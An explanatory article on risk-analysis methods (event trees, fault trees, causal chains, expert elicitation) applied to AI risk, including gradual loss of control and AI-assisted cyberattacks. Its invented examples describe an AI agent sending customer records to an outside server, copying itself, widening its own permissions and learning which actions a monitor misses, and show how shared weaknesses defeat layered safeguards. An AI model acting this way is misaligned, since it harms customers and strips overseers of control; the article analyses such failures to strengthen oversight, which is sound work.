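# Methods for analysing risks from many interacting failures, including gradual loss of control over AI

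## What a risk analysis does and how failures interact

Risk analysis is the study of what could go wrong in a system, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. Its quantitative form comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the landmark. The study's analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these into a probability for the whole accident.

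This works well when the events are few, known in advance and nearly independent. Many possible disasters don't meet these conditions. Several safeguards can share a weakness, one failure can cause the next, and some harms build up over years without any single event to quantify. A gradual loss of control over AI could involve all three. The term means a slow decline in people's ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems and the institutions that rely on them, with no single decisive event.

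### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Engineers still teach a definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) set out in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Anyone who analyses a risk, they argued, has three questions to answer. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the full set of triplets:

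R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An invented case shows what the set contains. Suppose an office building can have three sizes of fire.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire in one room | 1 in 100 | €10,000 | 1.11% |
| Fire on one floor | 1 in 1,000 | €1,000,000 | 0.11% |
| Fire destroys the building | 1 in 10,000 | €50,000,000 | 0.01% |

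The last column adds the probabilities from the bottom up. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these totals against damage the risk curve. Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the results gives an expected loss of €6,100 a year, but this single figure doesn't show that €5,000 of it comes from the fire that destroys the building. Kaplan and Garrick therefore rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability and consequence". The difference matters a great deal for rare, very large disasters.

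They also separated risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and it exists whether or not anyone is exposed to it. In their example, crossing the ocean in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing the same ocean in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one. The liner is a safeguard, which is anything people put in place to prevent, detect or stop a harmful event. They wrote the relation as risk = hazard / safeguards, which is symbolic and not meant for calculation. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. Knowing about a hazard is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows of a hole around the corner slows down.

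Nobody can list every scenario, as critics of the Reactor Safety Study pointed out and Kaplan and Garrick conceded. Kaplan and Garrick therefore added a category, number N + 1, for everything the analyst has not thought of, and gave it its own probability. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current TU Delft textbook, keeps this category. Kaplan and Garrick noted that analysts always have one piece of evidence about it, which is that no scenario of that kind has happened yet, or it would be on the list. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record, so it is weak for a technology a few years old and even weaker for a harm that takes ten years to become visible.

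Kaplan and Garrick's use of the word "probability" also matters for AI, where long records of failures rarely exist. They kept "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and used "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give the scale a fixed meaning, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A person who is as confident of some event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives that event a probability of 0.632. This lets an analyst assign a probability to something that has never happened, but it doesn't ensure that the estimate is good.

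### Building scenarios and estimating them

A risk model for AI covers the triplet in two tasks. In the first, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls scenario building, the analyst sets out the causal steps that lead from a hazard to a harm. In the second, risk estimation, the analyst assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps, using numbers where possible and a rating scale otherwise.

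They argue that scenarios and estimates are each of little use without the other. Scenarios alone can't help anyone choose between two precautions that compete for the same budget. When analysts make estimates without scenarios, they tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure, which in AI has mostly meant the capabilities of models. A high score on a hacking test indicates a hazard, but to estimate the risk, an analyst also needs to know who would use the model, against which targets, past which defences and with what damage. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, and they find that published work often provides the inputs without modelling the risk.

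They also find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect the dependencies between events. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argue the stronger claim that current methods cannot handle the number of variables in AI risk or the way those variables interact. This is a judgement by people who build such models, not the result of a test, though they are criticising their own field. They note, for example, that some models in the style of Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a framework for estimating losses from cyberattacks, treat their variables as independent or nearly so.

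### Independence

Two events are independent when learning that one of them happened does not change the probability of the other. Take a commuter whose car fails to start on 1 morning in 10 and whose bus fails to come on 1 morning in 10. Over 1,000 mornings the car fails 100 times. If the failures are independent, the bus is no less reliable on those 100 mornings than on any others, so it fails on 10 of them. The commuter is stranded on 10 mornings in 1,000, or 1 in 100. In symbols:

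P(car fails and bus fails) = P(car fails) × P(bus fails) = 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

Now suppose that both failures happen mostly in hard frost, and that on the 100 mornings when the car won't start the bus is missing 60 times. The commuter is stranded on 60 mornings in 1,000, six times as many as before. Yet the car still fails 1 time in 10 and so does the bus. A mechanic with the car's full history and a bus company with perfect records of its own could not discover the problem separately. The general rule, which holds with or without independence, replaces the second factor by a conditional probability:

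P(car fails and bus fails) = P(car fails) × P(bus fails, given that the car fails)

With frost, the second factor is 6/10 instead of 1/10. Finding that factor is much of the difficulty in analysing combined failures, because data on each part alone do not contain it.

### Four ways in which failures interact

Failures interact when knowing about each one separately is not enough to work out their combined effect or joint probability. This happens in at least four ways.

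**Failures can share a cause.** Frost, for example, can stop both the car and the bus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, may fail together if they use the same base model or the same tools. Buying from different suppliers may not fully solve this, since separately developed models sometimes process information in similar ways. The Report adds that evidence of correlated failures among agents in real use is still limited.

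**One failure can make another more likely.** Suppose an office building has two lifts and one breaks down. The other now carries everybody, wears faster and breaks down too. No outside cause damaged both lifts, and the order matters because repairing the first quickly would have spared the second. Mistakes can spread among AI agents in a similar way. When one agent divides a literature review among others, an error in one agent's work can become part of the material that another builds on.

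**Parts that each work as designed can combine badly.** Suppose someone with a cold takes a painkiller and a cold remedy, each at the dose on its label. Both contain paracetamol, and together they amount to an overdose. Neither medicine is faulty, so looking for a broken part would find nothing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that, similarly, risk can arise in organisations that use AI in layers of control even when every component behaves as its designers intended. Analysts who start from component failure rates have no rate to enter for such cases, because no component has failed.

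**Effects feed back over time.** A driver who follows satellite navigation everywhere gets less practice at finding the way, gets worse at it, and so relies on the device more. Each trip changes almost nothing, and there may be no trip on which anything fails, but the driver gradually becomes less able to cope if the device is wrong. A failure probability measured in the first year therefore no longer applies in the fifth.

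Real cases can mix these. The second lift might fail partly from overload and partly because both lifts came from the same bad batch. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Using a different supplier for the second lift would help with the bad batch but not with the overload.

### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control over AI now appears in law and in company policy. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists as examples California's Senate Bill 53, a proposed US federal law, the European Union's code for AI developers and the safety policies of several leading companies. Definitions of the term differ slightly, which affects what an analyst would count as loss of control.

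The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can choose to sign, defines loss-of-control risk as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, covering scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

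Read literally, the EU definition covers a model that ignores a shutdown command but is safely switched off a day later, while the Report's definition does not. However, the EU definition concerns "a model", in the singular, and nearly all the possible origins it lists are properties or behaviours of the model, such as deception or resistance to changes in its goals. It poorly fits the case of a ministry that has become unable to work without a dozen well-behaved AI systems. Other parts of the Code of Practice do cover interactions. They list contact with other AI systems as a source of risk, and the potential to trigger further risks or chain reactions as one characteristic of a systemic risk.

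The Report's phrase "extremely costly" is fairly new. The previous edition, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The new wording helps with slow processes because the cost of regaining control can rise year by year and could in principle be measured, whereas a path back either exists or doesn't. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition and bases its classification of incidents on the difference between extremely costly and impossible.

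Barrett and colleagues also collect two distinctions from earlier writers. A loss of control can be sudden, as in a quick takeover, or gradual. It can also be active, meaning that the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, or passive, meaning that people stop exercising meaningful oversight, whatever the AI system does. Either kind can be sudden or gradual, so there are four combinations, illustrated here with invented examples.

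| | Sudden | Gradual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Active** | An AI system copies itself to outside servers and blocks every attempt to shut it down | An agent widens its own permissions a little each week |
| **Passive** | A company hands its purchasing to AI agents and dismisses, on the same day, the staff who could check them | Officials follow AI advice for years, until none of them can judge it |

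The *International AI Safety Report* limits its discussion of loss of control to the active kind. It mentions the passive kind in a footnote and covers similar scenarios partly under human autonomy. This choice of scope does not imply that either kind is more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes gradual emergence as the most likely form, but this is a forecast, and there is no record of past losses of control to check it against.

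### An AI agent with three safeguards

One small example can illustrate most of the methods. Its numbers are invented, and they are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

A company runs an AI agent that does 1,000,000 tasks a year. In 1 of every 1,000 tasks, the agent starts an unauthorised action, such as sending customer records to an outside server. The company has three safeguards: an automatic monitor, a human reviewer and an emergency stop that cuts the agent's access. Each can stop the action alone, and each fails 1 time in 10.

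The agent starts 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 unauthorised actions a year. If the safeguards fail independently, the monitor misses 100 of these, the reviewer misses 10 of the 100, and the emergency stop fails on 1 of the 10:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 action a year

The figure of one a year is an average. If the actions are also independent of one another, the company has about a 37% chance that none gets through in a given year, about a 37% chance that exactly one does, and about a 26% chance that two or more do. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the scenario is an unauthorised action that passes all three safeguards, the likelihood is one in a million per task, and the consequence depends on what the action was.

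The three safeguards look strong together because the calculation multiplies their failure rates, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Independence has to hold for each pair and for all three together. Without it, what the company knows about each safeguard on its own is consistent with anything from no actions getting through each year, if the three never all fail on the same action, to 100, if they always fail together. Even that range assumes that each failure rate stays at 1 in 10 from year to year, and that the harm comes from an action the safeguards could recognise as unauthorised.

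## Causal chains, scenarios and event trees

A causal chain is an ordered list of steps from a hazard to a harm, each of which must happen for the harm to follow. An analyst can estimate the probability of the whole chain by estimating the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiplying the results.

Take an invented case of email fraud. A thief sends 1,000 messages that link to a false login page. Employees open 100 of them, and on 20 of those 100 occasions they type in their password. In 10 of the 20 cases the thief uses the password before anyone changes it. The probability that a message leads to a break-in is therefore:

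1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/100

### The chain rule

Each fraction after the first counts only the cases that got through all the earlier steps. Write A for opening the message, B for typing the password and C for the thief using it, with a vertical bar for "given". Then:

P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B)

This is the chain rule of probability, which extends the two-event rule for the car and the bus. It follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B | A) is P(A, B) divided by P(A), and P(C | A, B) is P(A, B, C) divided by P(A, B). Multiplying P(A) by these two fractions leaves P(A, B, C), because the other terms cancel. Like the two-event rule, the chain rule holds whether or not the events are independent. It can be extended to any number of events.

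The rule can split any joint risk into steps, however the events depend on each other, but it gives no guidance on which events to list, and it needs conditional probabilities that people rarely have data for. Suppose the company knows that thieves use 1 in 10 of all the passwords its staff have ever leaked. That figure is too low for the last step, because a password typed into a thief's own page goes straight to someone who wants to use it. If the company used 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 2, it would expect 2 break-ins from the 1,000 messages when it should expect 10.

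### Event trees

A causal chain follows one route to one harm, while an event tree also includes the routes on which something stops the harm. The analyst starts from a single initiating event and adds two branches at each safeguard, one for it working and one for it failing. In a reactor study, the initiating event might be a loss of coolant, and the branches would follow the safety systems and the operators' actions. Jackson and colleagues describe the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of event trees. Its analysts combined them with fault trees, which are diagrams that work backwards from the harm.

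For the company with the AI agent, the initiating event is an unauthorised action, which happens 1,000 times a year. Any of the three safeguards can stop it on its own, and each fails 1 time in 10.

| Monitor | Reviewer | Emergency stop | Calculation | Actions a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | 1,000 × 9/10 | 900 |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | 1,000 × 1/10 × 9/10 | 90 |
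| Fails | Fails | Works | 1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 9/10 | 9 |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 | 1 |

Three safeguards that each work or fail allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The tree needs only four rows, because once one safeguard has stopped the action, it doesn't matter whether the later ones would have worked. The tree can also record a different amount of damage for each row. Suppose the monitor blocks an action before it starts, but the emergency stop cuts the agent's access only after some customer records have left. Counting only the actions that got past all three safeguards would then miss the harm done by the nine that only the emergency stop catches.

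Every fraction in the table is conditional. The reviewer's 1/10 is the failure rate on actions that the monitor has already missed, and these may be the best disguised. If the reviewer misses half of them, 50 actions reach the emergency stop instead of 10, and 5 get through instead of 1. An event tree can represent dependent failures if the analyst knows the conditional failure rates. When these are unknown, analysts can estimate them with formal models of shared causes.

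An event tree also covers only one initiating event. Each branch point usually has just two outcomes, full success or full failure, so the tree can't represent a reviewer who notices something odd but doesn't act on it. The tree has no loops either, so later events can't change earlier branches.

### The same safeguards in series

Now suppose the company connects its safeguards in a row. The monitor must flag the action, the reviewer must confirm the flag, and then the emergency stop must work. The parts are the same as before and each still fails 1 time in 10, but the action stops only if all three succeed:

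P(all three work) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

P(the action gets through) = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

The company now has 271 harmful actions a year instead of 1. The monitor fails to flag 100 of the 1,000 actions. The reviewer wrongly dismisses 90 of the 900 flagged actions, and the emergency stop fails on 81 of the remaining 810.

The phrase "three safeguards, each 90% reliable" describes both arrangements, so a list of parts and failure rates isn't enough to estimate the risk. Adding a safeguard also reduces the risk in only one of them. A fourth independent safeguard that could act alone would cut the original figure from one action a year to one in ten years, but a fourth approval that had to succeed before the agent lost its access would raise the other figure from 271 to 344.

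Assuming that safeguards fail independently can be optimistic or cautious, depending on how the safeguards are connected. If any one safeguard is enough, failures that fall on the same actions raise the number of actions that get through from 1 towards 100. If all three must work, such failures lower the number from 271 towards 100, because they overlap instead of each letting different actions through.

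### A six-step method, tried on cyberattacks

The best-developed use of causal chains for AI risk concerns criminals and states that use AI to attack computer systems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method developed at the organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack. The method has six steps:

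1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, as a baseline.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI system of a given capability.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

At the centre is a product of four factors:

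expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 10 groups each make 30 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The total damage is 10 × 30 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $3 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the total rises to $12 million a year.

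**Scenarios and steps.** By one count, there were 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. Murray and colleagues kept nine for their cyber study, ranging from email fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. They favoured attacks with a long history and dropped unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They then split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. They included a tactic in the chain only if failing at it would end the attack.

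The steps in a ransomware attack on a small company include gaining higher privileges on the system (70% baseline probability of success), moving through the network (65%), deploying the ransomware (80%) and getting the victim to pay (about 30%). If these were the only steps, about 11% of attempts would succeed (0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.30).

**Expert elicitation.** Nobody has records of how much an AI system with a given test score helps a criminal through a given step, so the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for estimates, and nine took part. The questions used two sets of test problems, Cybench (hacking competition tasks) and BountyBench (real software vulnerabilities). Experts were asked to suppose that a particular problem was the hardest an AI system could solve reliably, then estimate an attacker's chance of success at a given step with that system's help. For each case,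 they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

Each expert had to give 50 such sets of answers for a single scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The human experts therefore covered only the ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

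**Simulation.** A computer draws one value for every factor from the ranges that a single expert gave and multiplies them. It repeats this many times across all the experts, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is. Drawing from one expert at a time preserves the links between that person's answers, since someone who expects AI to help with one step may well expect it to help with others.

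With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI system that could solve all the test problems. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across scenarios, so AI contributed to both the quantity and the quality of attacks.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues traced part of the fall to the language model, which often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, cutting off the high values, so that part is not evidence that AI hinders attackers.

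Human experts and the language model both estimated only one of the nine scenarios. The model's probabilities there stayed within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%, and the increase in total risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times as large as the model's. Given these gaps, the totals for the other eight scenarios, which rely on the model, deserve little weight. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

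They also tested their review process by falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging about the baseline, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the estimates of AI's effect are right.

### Bottlenecks as intervention points

Halving any one factor in a product halves the total, so the formula alone doesn't identify the best place to intervene. But AI has more room to raise the success rate of some steps than others. Suppose an attack has three steps with success rates of 90%, 90% and 5%, for a total of about 4%. An AI system that made one of the easy steps certain would multiply the total by 1.11, while one that made the hard step certain would multiply it by 20. The hard step is the attacker's bottleneck, so a defence that keeps it hard prevents the largest possible increase.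 For the same reason, experts in the cyber study weren't asked about AI's effect on steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

To compare steps within an attack, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a joint result among the factors that produced it. When the factors are multiplied together, each one's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. If AI doubles one factor and quadruples another, the total rises eightfold, and the shares are log 2 / log 8 = 1/3 and log 4 / log 8 = 2/3. The five tactics that stood out were gaining initial access, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and causing the final damage. The ranking varied a good deal, however. Initial access was among the most important steps in many scenarios, but its estimated success rate fell in others. Such a ranking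 could help a defender who faces a particular type of attacker, but it doesn't provide a general list of priorities.

In the written reasons for their estimates, the simulated experts repeatedly argued that dividing a network into isolated segments limits an attacker's movement however capable the AI is, and that offline backups limit what an attacker can achieve by encrypting data. Both measures are already standard advice. The exercise adds the argument that they should remain useful as AI improves, but a language model produced this argument and nobody has tested it.

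Developers' safeguards are a further intervention point, outside the nine chains. The models assume that attackers can use the full capabilities of an AI system, because determined users can currently get around most of these safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability of getting that access as another factor. Because this factor would appear in every scenario, a safeguard that worked would remove AI's contribution from all nine, whereas offline backups help with only some of them.

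Analysts can also identify bottlenecks by cost rather than probability. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work Murray and colleagues regard as complementary to their own, count any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck and measure how far AI lowers its cost. This works well for commercial crime but is harder to apply where time, money and knowledge all matter and have no common unit.

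### Risk pathways with rough probabilities

The cyber models start from known attacks, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, meaning what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. From each of these they trace risk pathways forwards to possible harms in society, and also backwards from the harms to whatever in the system would make them possible. Jackson and colleagues explain that the method looks for hazards from incompetence as well as competence. For example, a system could be dangerous because it gives bad medical advice or because it gives expert advice on poisons.

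A harm can grow or change along a pathway. The framework represents this with "propagation operators", and Murray and colleagues give adversarial exploitation as an example. Suppose an agent carelessly leaves a password in a public file. The mistake is minor until a criminal finds the file and uses the password to break in. An analyst who modelled only the agent's behaviour would miss the break-in.

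To estimate likelihood, the framework uses a chain rule with three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors place their estimates in broad bands, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, because Wisakanto and colleagues think that precise probabilities would imply too much certainty where there are few or no past cases. But ranges widen when multiplied. If each of the three terms is between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range may accurately reflect what people know, but it is too wide to show which of two precautions is better, even when one is five times as effective as the other.

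Murray and colleagues also note that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own nine are manageable but leave out most of what could happen. Even a very long list would have gaps because, as Wisakanto and colleagues warn, AI systems can create new ways to fail that no diagram of event sequences contains. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

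### Scenarios without probabilities

Most work on catastrophic AI risk assigns no probabilities, according to Jackson and colleagues. It describes who might act, with what capabilities and along what path, and deals with uncertainty by exploring several scenarios. Some of this work is quite systematic. For example, Murray and colleagues describe a method by Chin that characterises a risk along seven dimensions, such as intent and reach, and then maps the steps from hazard to harm for risks including loss of control.

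Scenarios of this kind are useful for finding gaps. For example, managers at a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients doctors should see first might ask what the staff would do if the system were down for a week, and discover that nobody has done the job by hand for two years. They can see that some practice would be worthwhile without knowing the probability of a week-long failure, because practice takes little effort and would help in many other scenarios. Writing out the steps also shows where two capabilities that seem harmless separately could do harm together, and which test results are relevant to each step.

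Touzet and colleagues pointed out that such scenarios help less when precautions compete for money. Jackson and colleagues add that qualitative work is hard to use for setting limits on acceptable risk. Qualitative forecasts are also hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome fits a claim that AI will "significantly" increase damage. A forecast of a tenfold increase would be easier to test.

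Vivid detail can also mislead readers, because a detailed story is often easier to believe than a bare one, even though added detail can't make it more probable. By the chain rule, each new detail multiplies the story's probability by a term that is at most 1. When a scenario is persuasive, it therefore helps to consider separately whether something of this general kind could happen and whether it would happen in this way.

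### Whether long chains understate the risk

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 90% each give about 35%, and ten at 50% give less than one in a thousand. Such a result can be too low for two main reasons.

**Correlated steps.** Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and get through each step 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and get through 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so an analyst who multiplies the averages over five steps estimates that 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of attackers get through all of them. But 59% of the skilled attackers and almost none of the unskilled ones get through all five, so the true figure is about 30%.

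The chain rule is still correct here, but the analyst wrongly used 50% for every step. Most of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled, so the probability of passing the next step is 82%, and the later probabilities are close to 90%. The cyber models partly avoid this mistake because each scenario fixes the type of attacker, and the experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic assuming that the previous one succeeded. Considering only the previous tactic is exact only if success at that tactic implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier ones make no further difference. The models also omit some links. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but their calculation doesn't include this effect.

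**Missing routes.** A chain gives the probability of one route to a harm. If five independent routes each have a 2% chance of causing the harm, the probability that at least one leads to the harm is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, so modelling only one route captures about a fifth of the risk. Analysts usually correct for this by adding a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens in a way the model leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick's extra category for scenarios nobody has thought of serves the same purpose. Murray and colleagues recognise the leak term's importance but set it to zero for simplicity, so their figures cover only the modelled scenarios, not the total risk.

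A single overall guess can also leave routes out. But an expert who estimates a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, may be drawing on knowledge of many routes without naming them. When the question is split, the expert has to name the routes, and any they forget are left out of the estimate. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when they judge that more detail would add more error than it removes. That seems sensible, but their method doesn't include a way to measure when that point is reached.

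Long chains don't always err on the low side. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that plain chains ignore common causes and hidden conditions, and gives a toy example about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. If AGI is feasible with a probability of 30%, and someone builds it 80% of the time when it is feasible, the chain gives 24%. The essay then adds incentives. There is a 60% chance of a strong incentive, in which case someone builds feasible AGI 90% of the time, against 5% without the incentive:

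0.30 × (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.168

The result falls to about 17%, and the essay treats the difference as an error caused by leaving incentives out. This is only partly convincing, because the bracket equals 56%, which contradicts the original 80%. The two calculations therefore assume different probabilities that people will build AGI if it is feasible. If the first estimate had been 56%, the short chain would have given the same 17%. The example does show that considering incentives can change an estimate a great deal, and it could just as easily have raised this one.

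The number of stages in a causal chain doesn't by itself determine whether the result is too high or too low. It also depends on whether each estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened, and whether the result claims to cover one route or all of them. Murray and colleagues expect their method to understate risks in which rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

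### Attackers who adapt

Attacks have stages, so misuse can be modelled as a chain of steps, but a chain that ends at the first failed step understates the risk if the attacker can try again. If each of three steps has a 30% chance of success, a single attempt succeeds 2.7% of the time. If the attacker can try each step up to three times, and the tries are independent, the chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance of passing all three rises to about 28%.

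To account for repeated attempts, the cyber study asks experts for the probability that an attacker succeeds at a tactic over the whole attack, however often the attacker uses it. This makes the question much harder, as Murray and colleagues concede, because experts have to imagine how many attempts there will be and how much the attacker learns from each.

Attackers can also change the chain. The ransomware group Cl0p was once known for double extortion, which means encrypting a victim's files and also threatening to publish stolen copies. It now increasingly skips the encryption and relies on the threat to publish. Offline backups are a strong defence against encryption, but they don't prevent publication. A bottleneck is therefore a good intervention point only if attackers can't easily go around it, and a model with one fixed chain can't show whether they can. An analyst can add alternative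 routes, but only those that somebody has thought of. The company's AI agent would create the same problem if it learned which actions the monitor tends to miss, because the monitor's failure rate would then no longer be 1 in 10.

The cyber models leave out new defences that defenders may adopt in response to AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to take up AI faster. If that is wrong, the estimates are too high. They also argue that the models are short-lived, and that analysts must keep revising, retiring and replacing them as criminals change their methods. This is a reasonable argument for the single year the models cover, but it is weaker for longer periods. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects over time.

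The models make predictions that people can check. One model predicts that each ransomware group would carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. The estimates need revising if no increase appears, but an increase would be hard to attribute to AI because AI systems and criminal practice are changing at the same time.

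## Fault trees and the smallest combinations of failures

Unlike an event tree, which works forwards, a fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 to analyse the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and engineers now use it for aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

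A flooded cellar makes a simple top event. The cellar floods if water gets in and the pump doesn't run. The pump doesn't run if its motor is broken or the power is out. "And" and "or" are the two basic gates of a fault tree. The output of an AND gate happens only if all of its inputs happen, while the output of an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. Say that water gets in during 1 storm in 10, the motor is broken in 1 storm in 50 and the power is out in 1 storm in 100. If these events are independent:

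P(pump doesn't run) = 1/50 + 1/100 − 1/5,000 = 0.0298

P(flood) = 1/10 × 0.0298 = 0.00298, or about 3 storms in 1,000

The 1/5,000 is the chance that the motor is broken and the power is out in the same storm. Without the subtraction, the sum would count those storms twice.

### From the top event to minimal cut sets

The analyst first has to define the top event precisely. "The AI system causes harm" is too vague, because nobody can list what would be enough to cause it. The analyst then identifies the direct causes of the top event, joins them with a gate, and does the same for each cause. The branches end at basic events, which are simple enough that someone can estimate their probabilities.

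The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event but wouldn't be if any one failure were removed. The cellar has two: {water, broken motor} and {water, power cut}. Water, a broken motor and a power cut together would also flood the cellar, but that combination isn't minimal.

*An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* calls minimal cut sets the qualitative result of the method. They are useful even before anyone has estimated a probability. For example, if a cut set contains only one event, a single failure can cause the outcome.

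Minimal cut sets also help analysts check a tree's logic. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The possible branches are convincing fake media AND human oversight that fails to detect it, OR AI-driven targeting of persuadable voters, OR amplification by a platform's recommendation algorithms. Under the usual rule that AND is applied before OR, amplification alone would be a minimal cut set, even with no fake media to amplify. Brackets that put the fake media into every combination would fix this. The example is only a quick illustration, but analysts can check a finished tree the same way, by considering whether the events in each cut set would be enough to cause the top event.

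### The AI agent with a shared log

In the company's event tree, about one unauthorised action a year got past all three safeguards. Now add one more event. The monitor, the reviewer and the emergency stop all rely on the same log of the agent's actions, and for 1 task in 1,000 the log records nothing. When that happens, all three are blind. The top event is an unauthorised action that no safeguard stops, and it requires all four of the following:

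- The agent starts an unauthorised action (U).
- The monitor doesn't stop it, because logging fails (L) or the monitor misses it (M).
- The reviewer doesn't stop it, because logging fails (L) or the reviewer misses it (R).
- The emergency stop doesn't stop it, because logging fails (L) or the stop itself fails (S).

With multiplication for AND and addition for OR, the tree becomes:

U × (L + M) × (L + R) × (L + S)

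Multiplying out the three brackets gives eight products. Seven of them contain L, and because a logging failure is enough to defeat all three safeguards, those seven reduce to L alone. The remaining product is M × R × S. The top event is therefore:

(U × L) + (U × M × R × S)

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Actions a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised action, logging failure | 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 |
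| Unauthorised action, monitor, reviewer and emergency stop all fail | 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 | 1 |

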